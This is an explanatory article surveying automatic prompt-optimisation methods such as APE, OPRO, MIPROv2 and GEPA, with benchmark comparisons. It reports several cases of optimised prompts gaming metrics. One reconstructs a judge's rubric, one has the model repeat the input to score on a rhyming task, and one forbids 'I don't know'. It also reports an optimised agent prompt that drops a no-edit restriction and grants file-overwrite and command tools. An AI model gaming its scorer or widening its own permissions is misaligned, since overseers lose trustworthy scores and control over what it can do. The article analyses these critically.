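Yang and Li got one large gain, on the financial task with OpenAI's GPT-6. The original prompt scored 0.7039 and GEPA's prompt scored 0.8914, a difference of 0.19. They report the gain as 0.14, based on a second run of GEPA's finished prompt, which scored 0.8441.

GEPA's prompt included style rules that closely matched the judge's scoring rubric. They required a summary in one of two templates, listed the metrics to include and warned that violations would score zero. Nobody had given GEPA the rubric, but the feedback on failed answers contained enough information to reconstruct it. When Yang and Li deleted these rules, the score fell from 0.8441 to 0.8092. They conclude that about 0.035 of the gain came from gaming the judge and about 0.105 from better instructions on matters such as accounting terms and the order of calculations.

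That division is less reliable than it looks, because the unchanged prompt's score fell by 0.047 between its first and second runs, more than it fell when the rubric section was removed.

"Gaming" may also be the wrong word. If the owner wants summaries in those templates, the prompt should ask for them, and the seed prompt was flawed because it didn't. The extra score is misleading only if the judge rewards the templates even though they don't make the analysis more useful to its readers.

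The same task shows why one optimiser's failure doesn't prove that a better prompt can't help. Yang and Li also tried ESPO, which diagnoses failures, proposes rewrites and adopts one only if it passes a statistical check. It adopted none and scored 0.7021, although GEPA had found a substantial improvement.

They also found that the same prompt scored 0.87 on GPQA-Diamond and then 0.65 two days later, apparently because the provider had changed something in its service. During outages, a commercial gateway also sent some requests meant for GPT-6 to a different model without announcing it. Anyone testing whether a better prompt can help should run the old and new prompts on the same day and record which model answered.

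### Gains and losses in teams of agents

Bai and Shi (2026), in *MAS-PromptBench*, found much larger effects in systems where several agents, each a language model with its own system prompt, work on a problem together. They adapted GEPA to rewrite one agent's prompt at a time, using 25 training and 25 validation examples. The agents ran on Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, with its reasoning mode switched off. Across nine tasks and several ways of organising the agents, the changes ranged from a gain of 24 points to a loss of 16.

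The 24-point gain came from agents working in a chain on BFCL, a test of whether models call software functions correctly. Bai and Shi built such chains in two software frameworks, CrewAI and LangGraph, and the comparison helps to explain the gain:

| Task | CrewAI chain, before and after | LangGraph chain, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Calling functions (BFCL) | 60 → 84 | 84 → 80 |
| Programming (APPS) | 62 → 80 | 82 → 84 |
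| Mathematics (MATH) | 58 → 62 | 74 → 74 |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 53 → 56 | 75 → 78 |

On function calls, optimisation raised the weaker system to the other's starting level, and on programming it nearly did so. In mathematics and science, the CrewAI chain started 16 to 22 points behind and stayed well behind, so something other than prompt wording was probably holding it back.

Bai and Shi suggest that optimisation works best where an agent's behaviour is explicit and easy to check, as with function calls and code. They also found larger gains when agents exchanged messages in a fixed format. With GEPA, the average gain was 4.3 points for fixed-format messages and 1.6 for free-form ones. But the fixed-format systems started lower, at 17.9 rather than 21.1, so most of their larger gain made up for the worse start, and the two finished about level, at 22.1 and 22.8. With an adapted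 version of MIPROv2, the fixed-format systems finished ahead, by 24.1 to 21.3.

Larger teams gained less, and the average change on two tasks fell from +2.4 points with two agents to −2.1 with ten. Bai and Shi think that improvements to one agent get lost as messages pass between many others. That would be a dependence between agents, which Zhang and colleagues didn't find between pairs of modules. Both results can be right, since a pair has far fewer handovers than a team of ten. But Bai and Shi didn't test for interactions directly, and overfitting to so few examples could also explain some of the losses.

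The largest gain, 24 points on BFCL, is weakly supported. All the BFCL scores are multiples of four, which suggests a test of 25 questions, so the gain would be six more right answers. The 16-point loss is better supported because it came from a test of apparently 100 mathematics problems, on which agents worked independently and then voted. Bai and Shi tried to prevent such losses by keeping the old prompts unless the new ones did better in validation, but 25 validation examples were too few for this to work.

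Optimisation also changed some of the agents' limits. In a system for fixing software bugs, the seed prompt for an agent called the navigator allowed it to read and search files but told it not to edit them. The optimised prompt omitted that instruction and listed tools for overwriting files and running commands. For this way of organising the agents, Bai and Shi report that the share of bugs fixed rose from 30.0% to 33.3%. The scores suggest a test of 30 bugs, so the gain would be one bug.

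### Good fixed prompts

A seed prompt can be a very low bar. Singh (2026), in *MAGE*, compared optimisers with prompts that a person could write in a few minutes. The executor was GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, and the task was multi-step arithmetic, with 30 training and 50 test questions. The results, averaged over five runs, were:

| Prompt | Test score |
|---|---|
| Plain seed prompt | 62.4% |
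| General request for step-by-step reasoning | 68.0% |
| Fixed, structured prompt for mathematics | 70.0% |
| Prompt from Singh's version of GEPA | 34.0% |
| Prompt from MAGE, which adds a memory and other features to GEPA | 46.4% |

Singh concludes that with so few examples, a well-designed fixed prompt beats optimisers that reflect on failures. There is reason to doubt that the fall from 62.4% to 34.0% shows extreme overfitting. In one run that Singh documents, GEPA's seed prompt scored only 33.3% on the training questions, which is too far below 62.4% to be chance. Either the training questions were much harder than the test questions, or the optimisation runs used different scoring from the fixed prompts. If the scoring differed, GEPA may have lost little or nothing. On a second benchmark, of logic puzzles, GEPA's prompts scored 79.2%, the same as the unchanged seed prompt.

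The comparison among the fixed prompts doesn't have this problem. Asking the model to reason added six to eight points without an optimiser. DSPy's ready-made reasoning module did about as well, scoring 71.1% before MIPROv2 optimised it and 68.9% afterwards, a difference well within the noise. A headroom test should therefore include a few sensible handwritten prompts among its candidates. If one of them achieves most of the possible gain, an optimiser may add little.

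A shortage of examples doesn't explain every failure. In *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026) gave an optimiser 100, 200 or 300 examples on each of six tasks, again with GPT-4o mini. On 200 test questions per task, the optimised prompts averaged between 74.0% and 74.3%, compared with 74.5% for the original prompts.

Their setup left the optimiser little room to improve the prompts. The original prompts already specified the answer format and excluded explanations, and the meta-prompt required the optimiser to preserve that format. The baseline therefore already included the easy gains from formatting, and the optimiser could not add the request for visible reasoning that had helped Singh's model.

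The examples themselves did seem useful. When Krazius and colleagues added to each question the five most similar solved examples from a pool of 300, the average rose to 78.3%. Rewriting the instructions hadn't captured what those examples contained.

### Where the headroom comes from

Much of the disagreement between these results comes from how much better the model could do with fuller instructions than with the seed prompt. The gap was wide on HelpSteer2, where Claude Haiku 4.5 could produce a better format than it normally did, and on the financial task, where the seed prompt left out things the judge checked for. GEPA's own benchmark gains were also often improvements on one-line instructions.

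Singh gives an extreme example, in which a very small model acted as a phone assistant. It was supposed to call a taxi-booking function whenever a user wanted to travel, but it did so for only 5% of requests and usually set an alarm instead. After optimisation, it called the right function 95% of the time. But booking a taxi was the right response to every request, so a person could probably have achieved this by adding a sentence to the prompt.

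The gap was narrow where the seed prompt already contained the important instructions, as in the experiments by Krazius and colleagues. Newer models can also narrow it, because reasoning models work through a problem without being told to, which removes one of the easiest gains. Benjamin Wilson, an engineer at the forecasting site Metaculus, optimised prompts for predicting future events. With GPT-4.1, the best optimised prompt scored 21.5 and the original scored 15.0. With DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, both optimised prompts scored below the original's 20.3. The margins of error overlap in both cases, so this is only weak evidence that reasoning models benefit less from optimised prompts.

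A better prompt can still make a recent model somewhat more accurate, even when the existing prompt is long. *Reproducible Evaluation as the Substrate for Safe Prompt Compression in Production Agents* (2026) describes an assistant for shopkeepers, in commercial use, with a prompt of about 36,000 tokens. The researchers used GEPA to shorten the prompt separately for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. None of the models became less accurate, and one became more accurate. The researchers ran the old and new prompts five times on each of 196 held-out cases and calculated a confidence interval for the difference.

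The furniture shop can start with less work by reading its model's mistakes. Suppose the model, using the seed prompt, rates the polite complaint about the cracked cot as "low". The model can almost certainly recognise that a cracked cot is dangerous, so the shop can add "Go by danger and loss, not tone" and run both prompts on a couple of hundred past complaints. A clear jump in accuracy would mean that a better prompt can help and that an optimiser might find further gains. If the mistakes are about facts unavailable to the model, such as which lamps the manufacturer has recalled, the shop should give it the recall list.

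## Optimisers that propose many prompts and keep the best

The simplest optimisers use a model to write a batch of prompts, then score each one and keep the best. They need only a program, some examples and a way to score the results, so the furniture shop could run one as soon as it knows a better prompt might help.

### Guessing the instruction

APE uses a meta-prompt from Honovich and colleagues to give the optimiser model five input-output pairs and have it guess the instruction behind them. Repeating this many times produces many different guesses. From five of the shop's labelled complaints, one guess might be "Rate how angry the customer is" and another "Rate how dangerous the problem is".

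To save rollouts, Zhou and colleagues first score every guess on a small random set of training examples. They drop the low scorers, test the rest on fresh examples, and repeat until only a few guesses remain, which they score on the whole training set. They would probably drop the guess about anger early, because it gives the wrong answer for both the furious email about a catalogue and the polite one about the cracked cot.

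In Zhou and colleagues' tests of APE, generating more candidate instructions gave better results, but each increase helped less than the one before. APE matched human-written instructions with 64 candidates, and they settled on 50 as the default. Weaker models wrote good instructions less often, but scoring picked out the ones they did write.

Scoring also selects instructions that succeed for the wrong reason. One task was to find a word that rhymes with the input. Four of the five top-scoring instructions told the model to repeat the input word, which earned nearly full marks because every word rhymes with itself.

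### Using earlier scores

APE doesn't use the scores of earlier prompts when it proposes new ones, but OPRO includes them in the meta-prompt. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024), a study of small models as optimisers, prints an example for grade-school mathematics, where the task is to write an opening sentence for the answer. The example lists earlier attempts with their scores, including "The number asked for is" (39), an empty line (40) and "Let's solve the problem" (72). A few sample problems follow, and the model has to write a better sentence.

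In the original experiments, Yang and colleagues listed the 20 best instructions so far, from worst to best, with three random training examples. The model wrote eight new instructions at each step. In one run the training score rose like this:

| Step | Instruction | Training score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Let's solve the problem. | 60.5 |
| 2 | Let's think carefully about the problem and solve it together. | 63.2 |
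| 4 | Let's break it down! | 71.3 |
| 6 | Let's do the math! | 78.2 |
| 107 | Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step. | 80.2 |

Most of the gain came within six steps. The full 200 steps would have required scoring 1,600 instructions on about 260 problems each, or more than 400,000 rollouts, so it is worth stopping early.

To check whether the list of scores helped, Yang and colleagues had the same model write 50 instructions at once, without any history. None beat "Let's solve the problem". OPRO's results also got worse when they removed the scores but kept the list in order. Zhou and colleagues had found little benefit from extra rounds, but in those rounds they only asked the model to reword an instruction without changing its meaning, and gave it no scores.

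### Combining instructions and demonstrations

A program with several modules is harder to optimise because usually only its final output is scored. Suppose the shop splits its program into one module that rates the urgency, one that finds the relevant shop policy and one that writes the reply. A bad reply lowers the score, but the score doesn't show which module's prompt was at fault.

*Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIPRO, an optimiser for such programs. DSPy's current version, MIPROv2, prepares several options for every module and then searches for the best combination.

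MIPROv2 begins by taking demonstrations from the program's own successful runs, as DSPy's basic optimiser does, and builds several alternative sets for each module. Researchers call this use of successful runs bootstrapping. A run can succeed despite a poor intermediate step, and that step then becomes a demonstration too. If the model running the program rarely succeeds, a stronger model can produce the runs instead. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues used GPT-4o in this way for their two hardest tasks.

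Next, the optimiser model drafts instructions using summaries of the training data and the program's code, some of the bootstrapped demonstrations and a randomly chosen tip. To write the data summary, a model reads the examples in batches and notes patterns until it has nothing to add, then condenses its notes into two or three sentences.

The tips are meant to make the drafts differ. One recommends keeping the instruction clear and concise, and another suggests a scenario with high stakes. The high-stakes tip explains some strange results. In one run on identifying irises from their measurements, the best instruction told the model that a rare species was on the brink of extinction. With that instruction, the model identified 34 of 75 training flowers correctly, compared with 26 with the plain instruction.

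Then comes the search. With ten instructions and ten sets of demonstrations for each module, every module has $10\times10=100$ possible prompts, and the three modules together have

$$100\times100\times100=1{,}000{,}000$$

possible combinations. Scoring each on 300 examples would take 300 million rollouts. In their experiment on Wikipedia questions, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues had 810,000 combinations and a budget of about 300 trials on small batches.

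MIPROv2 therefore has to learn from a tiny sample. It uses the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator, a form of Bayesian optimisation, to predict from past results which untested options are worth trying. The estimator divides past trials into a small group with the best scores and a larger group with the rest. It then favours options that are common in the best group and rare in the other.

Suppose the shop's search has run 25 trials, and five count as good. Instruction 7 for the reply module appears in three of the five good trials and two of the other 20, or 60% against 10%. Instruction 2 appears in one good trial and eight others, or 20% against 40%. The next trial is therefore much more likely to use instruction 7 than instruction 2. Untried options keep a small chance of being selected, so the search doesn't settle too soon. The estimator also models combinations of options, so it can detect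 when an instruction works well only with certain demonstrations.

If modules are as independent as Zhang and colleagues' test suggested, the shop could choose each module's prompt separately and compare only 300 prompts instead of a million combinations.

To save computation, MIPROv2 by default scores each combination on only 35 validation examples. These scores are rough: a program that gets 60% right in the long run will score more than eight points above or below that in about a third of batches. After every five trials, MIPROv2 therefore scores the combination with the best average so far on the whole validation set. It finally selects the combination with the best full score.

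### What the search found

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues tested their optimisers with Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, as the executor. Scores are on held-out examples, averaged over five runs. The demonstrations-only column is for a simpler optimiser that tries random sets of demonstrations.

| Task | Unoptimised | Instructions only | Demonstrations only | Both (MIPRO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles with negation | 69.1 | 71.5 | 75.4 | 79.4 |
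| Wikipedia questions | 36.1 | 36.8 | 45.8 | 46.4 |
| Finding evidence for claims | 25.3 | 33.1 | 37.2 | 39.0 |
| Wikipedia questions with format rules | 6.0 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 23.3 |
| Identifying irises | 40.9 | 36.4 | 94.1 | 88.6 |
| Irises, with a misspelling in the prompt | 32.0 | 56.7 | 58.7 | 68.7 |
| Diagnosing heart disease | 26.8 | 25.8 | 79.2 | 74.2 |

Demonstrations improved scores more than instructions did on every task except the one with format rules. Some sets of demonstrations worked much better than others, and Opsahl-Ong and colleagues infer from this that good ones teach successful reasoning as well as the form of the answer. But form must matter too. The heart disease task had yes-or-no answers, so guessing would get about half of them right, and a score of 26.8 suggests that the metric marked many answers wrong because of how the model wrote them.

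The task with format rules is closest to the shop's situation. Answers that were people had to be in lower case, places had to have no punctuation, dates had to be followed by "Peace!", and anything else had to be in capitals. The seed instruction stated all four rules, and the metric checked them.

In one run that optimised only instructions, the winning prompt kept just one of the owner's four rules, the one about capitals. It made a single exception, apparently copied from an example by the optimiser model, for a question about the GDP of the country where the first woman to win a Nobel Prize in physics was born. The average training score still rose from 13.8 to 26.6, probably because the small model could follow one simple rule more reliably than four.

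### When every score is expensive

A company that changes its chatbot's system prompt may have to wait weeks to learn whether users are more satisfied, and then get only one number, so it can't run hundreds of trials. *Embedding by Elicitation* (Lin, Letham and colleagues, May 2026) presents ReElicit, a Bayesian method developed at Meta for this situation.

MIPROv2 chooses from a fixed list of drafts. ReElicit can write new system prompts throughout the search, but it first needs a way to describe prompts in numbers:

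1. The optimiser model studies the prompts tested so far and their scores, and proposes a few features that might explain the differences. For a task about spotting sarcasm, one feature was how explicitly the prompt lists the signs of sarcasm.
2. The model rates every prompt from 0 to 1 on each feature, this time without the scores. It proposes several sets of features, and the program keeps the set that best predicts scores left out of the calculation.
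3. A statistical model called a Gaussian process predicts the score for any combination of ratings, along with the uncertainty of the prediction. The program picks combinations that offer the largest expected improvement, either because the predicted score is high or because so little is known that the true score might be.
4. The optimiser model writes prompts to match those ratings, rates its own drafts, and revises them to close the gap. The program scores the new prompts and returns to the first step.

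Lin and colleagues limited each run to 30 scored prompts, in six batches of five. They used Llama 3.1 8B to carry out the prompts on ten tasks and repeated each experiment with 30 random seeds. ReElicit did at least as well as a version of APE in 78% of comparisons and as a version of OPRO in 79%.

The differences were mostly small. Averaged over the ten tasks, ReElicit scored 58.8, APE 57.3 and OPRO 56.8. APE was competitive even though it wrote all its prompts from the task description and did not use earlier scores. When Lin and colleagues replaced the Bayesian choice of ratings with a random one, the average fell by only 0.7 points.

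These scores also probably overstate how well the prompts would do on new questions, because each is the best of 30 prompts' scores on the same questions that guided the search. A prompt gets the same benchmark score each time, whereas user satisfaction varies for reasons unrelated to the prompt. The study supports using ReElicit with a few noise-free scores, but it didn't test the live, noisy measurements that motivated the method.

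### What people choose, and when to use these methods

Before a run, somebody has to decide how many candidates to generate, whether prompts may contain demonstrations, and how much to spend. The shop could start MIPROv2 like this:

```python
optimizer = dspy.MIPROv2(metric=metric, auto="light",
    max_bootstrapped_demos=0, max_labeled_demos=0)
better = optimizer.compile(handle, trainset=train, valset=val)
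```

The `auto` setting can be "light", "medium" or "heavy", and determines the number of candidates and trials. If these are set by hand, there must be enough trials to learn about all the options. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues' rule of thumb is to run more trials than the number of candidates for each choice multiplied by the number of choices in a combination. The three-module program has six choices, because each module needs an instruction and a set of demonstrations, so with ten candidates for each choice it needs more than 60 trials by this rule.

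The two zeros keep demonstrations out of the final prompts. By default, DSPy allows up to four bootstrapped demonstrations and up to four taken directly from the training data. Given the results above, leaving them out may lose much of the gain. But demonstrations make every request longer and more expensive. They would also contain real customers' complaints, which the shop may not want to send to a model provider with every new complaint.

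DSPy's guide recommends matching the optimiser to the amount of data. It suggests simple bootstrapping for around ten examples and a random search over sets of demonstrations for 50 or more. It recommends full MIPROv2 runs only for people with at least 200 examples and the budget for 40 or more trials. A typical simple run costs about $2 and takes ten minutes. Chen used MIPROv2's heavy setting with GPT-4.1 mini and paid an average of $10.84 per benchmark.

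At these prices, proposing many prompts and keeping the best is a sensible first choice for short tasks with clear scores, such as sorting complaints. In Chen's audit, the plain version of this method matched GEPA's average, which also supports trying it before anything more elaborate.

This approach is less suitable when the program fails for a reason someone could explain. If a reply scores zero because it promises a refund, MIPROv2 records the zero and becomes less likely to choose that combination again. But it wrote all its instructions before the search began, so if none of them mentions refunds, it can't add a rule against promising them. OPRO can write new instructions during the search, but it bases them only on scores and a few examples. Yang and colleagues tried giving it examples that earlier instructions had got wrong, and the results were about the same. They concluded that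 the model couldn't work out the causes from the errors alone. Neither optimiser would use the written feedback in the shop's metric.

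## Optimisers that read failures and rewrite the prompt

An optimiser that reads the written feedback from the furniture shop's metric can add the refund rule directly to the next prompt, instead of trying wordings until one happens to score well.

The record of a run, called a trace, can help in the same way. It contains each module's input, reasoning and output, and the results of any tool calls. If a reply quotes the wrong delivery charge, the score is low whether the policy module found the wrong page or the reply module misread the right one. The trace shows which module failed, and so which prompt needs work. Agrawal and colleagues make the same point about code, where a program that doesn't compile scores zero but the compiler's message usually points to the faulty line.

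The optimiser model may misunderstand a failure, which makes its written diagnosis useless. In 2023, OPRO performed no better when it was shown wrong answers. Models have since become much better at explaining mistakes, but optimisers still test every rewrite.

### Criticism as a "gradient"

ProTeGi, a 2023 method, has a model criticise a prompt's failures and then edit the prompt. It keeps the best few edited prompts for the next round, and saves rollouts by testing promising candidates more than poor ones. In *Simplicity is Enough*, Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues (2026) point out that people have to tune its search settings for each task, and that it handles only a single prompt.

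TextGrad applies the idea to programs with several modules. It starts with a criticism of the final output and works backwards. In the shop's program, a model might note that the reply quoted the wrong policy, work out what the policy module should have returned, and then suggest a change to that module's prompt. Each step backwards takes another model call.

Both methods borrow the word "gradient" from neural network training, where a small enough step in the direction the gradient indicates is certain to reduce the error on the examples used to calculate it. Written criticism offers no such guarantee. It is a guess about the cause of a failure and has no magnitude, and an edit that fixes one problem may cause ten others. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) therefore conclude in *AutoSaddler* that each edit is a hypothesis that needs an experiment.

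### GEPA step by step

GEPA keeps a pool of candidates, each of which is a complete set of prompts for the program. It works like this:

1. Split the data in two. The training examples provide failures to read, and the validation examples provide only scores.
2. Put the seed prompts in the pool, run them on every validation example and store each score separately.
3. Choose a candidate from the pool as the parent.
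4. Choose one module of the program. GEPA takes the modules in turn, so that each gets its share of rewrites.
5. Run the parent on three training examples and record the scores, the traces and any written feedback.
6. Give the optimiser model the module's current instruction with these records, and ask for a new instruction.
7. Run the program with the new instruction on the same three examples. If the average score hasn't risen, discard the rewrite and go back to step 3.
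8. If it has risen, add the new candidate to the pool, score it on every validation example and go back to step 3.
9. When the budget runs out, return the candidate with the highest average validation score.

GEPA uses most of its rollouts for validation. For the Wikipedia questions, it had 6,871 rollouts and 300 validation examples. Scoring the seed prompts takes 300 rollouts, each proposal takes six, and each accepted proposal takes another 300, so the run can accept at most 21 rewrites. Across the benchmarks, Agrawal and colleagues found that GEPA needed only 79 to 737 training rollouts to reach its best results.

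This makes GEPA a poor choice for very small budgets. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), 15 of 21 GEPA runs with a limit of 250 calls returned the five-word seed prompt unchanged. With 1,000 calls, only 5% of runs did.

The three-example test in step 7 takes little compute but is crude. If the old and new prompts both give the right answer 60% of the time, and all answers are independent, the new prompt will still pass about 34% of the time. A much better prompt, right 80% of the time, will fail about 46% of the time. Validation catches most of the bad prompts that pass, but GEPA never retests the good ones it discarded.

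### Choosing which prompt to build on

The obvious parent is the candidate with the best average, but GEPA uses a different rule. Suppose the pool contains three candidates with these scores on four validation examples:

| Candidate | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

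GEPA finds the best score on each example. A and C tie for it on example 1, only A reaches it on example 2, and only B reaches it on example 3. All three tie at 0 on example 4.

GEPA then drops any candidate that another one dominates, by doing at least as well on every example and better on at least one. It drops C because A dominates it, but keeps B because B solved an example that A didn't. The remaining candidates form a Pareto front, hence the name GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto.

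Finally, GEPA draws the parent at random, in proportion to the number of examples on which each remaining candidate has the best score:

$$P(A)=\frac{3}{3+2}=\frac{3}{5},\qquad P(B)=\frac{2}{3+2}=\frac{2}{5}.$$

A greedy optimiser would always choose A and never build on B. But example 3 might be the polite complaint about the cracked cot, and B's prompt might be the only one with a rule about danger. A rewrite of B can keep that rule and fix the rest.

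Example 4 counts for both candidates although neither solved it. Without that example, the probabilities would be 2/3 and 1/3. On a hard task with many unsolved examples, the draw is therefore closer to an even choice among the candidates on the front.

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA's rule for choosing candidates by replacing it and leaving the rest of the system unchanged. Across four tasks with Qwen3 8B, standard GEPA gained an average of 12.4 points. Always choosing the best candidate gained 6.1 points, and keeping the best four, as ProTeGi does, gained 5.1. On one task, the version that always chose the best candidate ended six points below the seed prompt.

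An optional step called Merge combines two candidates that share an ancestor but improved different modules. It raised the average by about one point with GPT-4.1 mini and lowered it by more than two with Qwen3 8B, so it isn't a safe default.

### The benchmark results

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six tasks. HotpotQA is the set of Wikipedia questions from the opening example. HoVer requires a system to find the Wikipedia articles needed to check a claim, and IFBench tests whether a model follows precise constraints. In PUPA, a trusted model rewrites private requests before sending them to an outside model. AIME and LiveBench-Math are sets of mathematics problems.

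| Task | Qwen3 8B: seed | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GPT-4.1 mini: seed | MIPROv2 | TextGrad | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 38.0 | 58.0 | 62.3 | 69.0 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 46.3 | 48.3 | 47.7 | 51.7 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 47.8 | 49.2 | 48.6 | 52.7 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 78.6 | 83.4 | 85.7 | 94.5 |
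| AIME | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 49.3 | 51.3 | 46.7 | 59.3 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 58.2 | 61.8 | 63.8 | 64.1 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 | 53.0 | 58.7 | 59.1 | 65.2 |

The prompt optimisers had roughly equal rollout budgets on each task. TextGrad could not use GEPA's separate feedback for each module because the software that Agrawal and colleagues ran it in doesn't support such feedback.

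In their 2026 abstract, Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA beat the reinforcement-learning method GRPO by an average of 6 percentage points across six tasks, and by up to 19 points, with up to 35 times fewer rollouts. The first version reported a 10% lead across four tasks. The two mathematics tasks explain the difference, because GRPO won on AIME and nearly tied with GEPA on LiveBench-Math.

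The "35 times" figure comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts and GRPO used 24,000. GEPA's total budget for that task was 3,593 rollouts, and across tasks its budget averaged about a sixth of GRPO's. IFBench is also an odd benchmark for comparing speed, because GRPO's final score there was lower than the seed prompt's.

GEPA's average lead over MIPROv2 in the table is 7.0 percentage points with Qwen3 8B and 6.6 with GPT-4.1 mini. The same abstract reports a lead of more than 10 points, which is true of only some tasks. Its example is a 12-point lead on AIME, where MIPROv2's prompt scored seven points lower than the seed prompt.

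### Repeat experiments

These were single runs, so it matters whether other researchers get similar results. Chen ran GEPA again, once per task. Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues (2026), in *FAPO*, ran it three times per task, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the optimiser model. The table shows how many points GEPA added with GPT-4.1 mini as the executor:

| Task | Original | Chen | Kassianik and colleagues |
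|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | +31.0 | +28.9 | +30.5 |
| HoVer | +5.3 | +9.3 | +15.8 |
| IFBench | +4.9 | +1.7 | +29.0 |
| PUPA | +15.9 | +9.3 | +22.3 |
| AIME | +10.0 | +8.0 | +1.6 |
| LiveBench-Math | +5.9 | +8.4 | +11.5 |

GEPA improved on the seed prompt every time, and the big gain on HotpotQA is real. The gains that Kassianik and colleagues found on IFBench and PUPA look large partly because their program started from a lower score. On IFBench it scored 26 with the seed prompt, compared with 48 in the other two experiments.

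The AIME result is the weakest. The test has only 30 problems, so a ten-point difference is three problems. Dumitrescu and colleagues scored five times each of the prompts that Agrawal and colleagues had released. With GPT-4.1 mini as the optimiser model for every method, none averaged more than 50.7 on AIME, well below GEPA's original 59.3. On IFBench, GEPA had led MIPROv2 by 3.6 points in the original single run, but over five runs the two effectively tied, with MIPROv2 averaging 51.6 and GEPA 50.8.

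A case study by Kassianik and colleagues helps to explain the gain on HotpotQA. The metric requires an exact match with the reference answer, so a correct answer inside a long sentence scores zero. They ran their own optimiser, FAPO, on the same program with GPT-4.1 mini. Its first rewrite added an instruction to answer briefly, which raised the validation score from 39.2 to 65.7. The second added an instruction to always give an answer, and the score rose to 70.3. A person who had read twenty wrong answers could have written both rules, and with them alone the program scored about as well as it did with GEPA's long prompts.

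The second rule is also a policy decision. The metric scores an honest "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so forbidding it can raise the score. Many owners of a question-answering system would rather allow it.

*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports another gain that came from format. GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 85.2% to 90.8%. The new prompt told the model to print only the final answer and to write exact values instead of decimals. Responses also came about 30% sooner on average, because the model no longer wrote an explanation after reasoning. A handwritten prompt raised the score by two points, which was within the noise.

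GEPA doesn't always find the available improvement. In experiments by Kassianik and colleagues with GPT-5.4 mini on HotpotQA, GEPA raised the score only from 55.6 to 56.2, while FAPO reached 69.6 by changing nothing but prompts.

### Prompt optimisation and reinforcement learning

GRPO trains a model by comparing several of its answers to the same question. In the runs by Agrawal and colleagues, Qwen3 8B answered each training question 12 times. Suppose three answers are right and get a reward of 1, while the other nine get 0. The average reward is 0.25, so each right answer is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. Training then makes the above-average answers more likely and the below-average ones less likely.

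If all 12 answers are wrong, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from the question. A reflective optimiser can still learn from these failures if the traces or feedback show what went wrong.

Agrawal and colleagues trained on four questions per step for 500 steps, for a total of 24,000 rollouts. They used LoRA, which saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of added ones. They tried several settings by hand and used validation scores to decide when to stop training.

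GRPO might have done better with different training settings. The learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the weights, was 0.00001. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) describes LoRA training of a larger Qwen model at rates 10 to 20 times higher. Agrawal and colleagues also accumulated gradients for 20 steps before each update. If those are the same steps as the 500, the weights changed only 25 times. GRPO gained one point on HotpotQA, where GEPA gained 20 by changing the wording, which suggests that the weight updates were too small or too few.

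GEPA and GRPO also received different feedback. On HotpotQA, GEPA's feedback named the documents that the search had missed, while GRPO received only a score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the general point that richer feedback may improve the optimisation of either prompts or weights. The comparison therefore can't show that optimising text is better than optimising weights.

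Agrawal and colleagues also tried GRPO on all the model's weights, using a simpler version of HoVer, and found a similar gap in GEPA's favour. Their results are good evidence that GEPA can achieve a lot with a few thousand rollouts, but much weaker evidence that GEPA would beat well-tuned reinforcement learning. Chang and Chen (2026), in *Naive Prompt Optimization*, found that GRPO did better than prompt optimisers on some interactive games.

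Rollout counts don't directly measure financial cost. The GPT-4.1 mini experiments cost Agrawal and colleagues less than $500 in total, including $86 for GEPA's six runs. GRPO needed a graphics processor with 80 GB of memory for training and other graphics processors to generate answers.

For a busy service, optimising prompts can cost more overall than training the model's weights, even if the optimisation run is cheap. Every request has to include the longer prompts, whereas trained weights add nothing to the request. In Chen's experiments, GEPA's prompts for HotpotQA came to about 2,100 tokens, which is about two billion tokens of instructions over a million questions.

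Teams can also combine prompt optimisation with reinforcement learning. *P^2O* (2026) uses GEPA to find prompts under which the model sometimes succeeds on hard training examples, which otherwise give reinforcement learning little or no signal. *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2026) trains a model under several system prompts at once and uses the same runs to improve those prompts.

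### Simpler methods with similar scores

GEPA writes new prompts, reads failures, and keeps a varied pool of candidates. In the audit introduced earlier, Chen removed the last two parts to see how much they contributed. What remained was the plain propose-and-select method, which scored each prompt on 15 to 50 validation examples. With GPT-4.1 mini, the results were:

| Task | GEPA: score | GEPA: rollouts | Plain method: score | Plain method: rollouts |
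|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 65.0 | 6,871 | 59.0 | 1,020 |
| HoVer | 49.7 | 7,051 | 54.7 | 7,068 |
| IFBench | 49.8 | 3,593 | 51.5 | 620 |
| PUPA | 90.1 | 2,426 | 94.1 | 920 |
| AIME | 48.0 | 1,839 | 48.0 | 320 |
| LiveBench-Math | 64.2 | 1,839 | 59.5 | 620 |
| Average | 61.14 | 3,936 | 61.14 | 1,761 |

The plain method cost $7.70 per task on average, and GEPA cost $11.34. With Qwen3 8B, the average scores were also close, at 62.1 for the plain method and 62.5 for GEPA.

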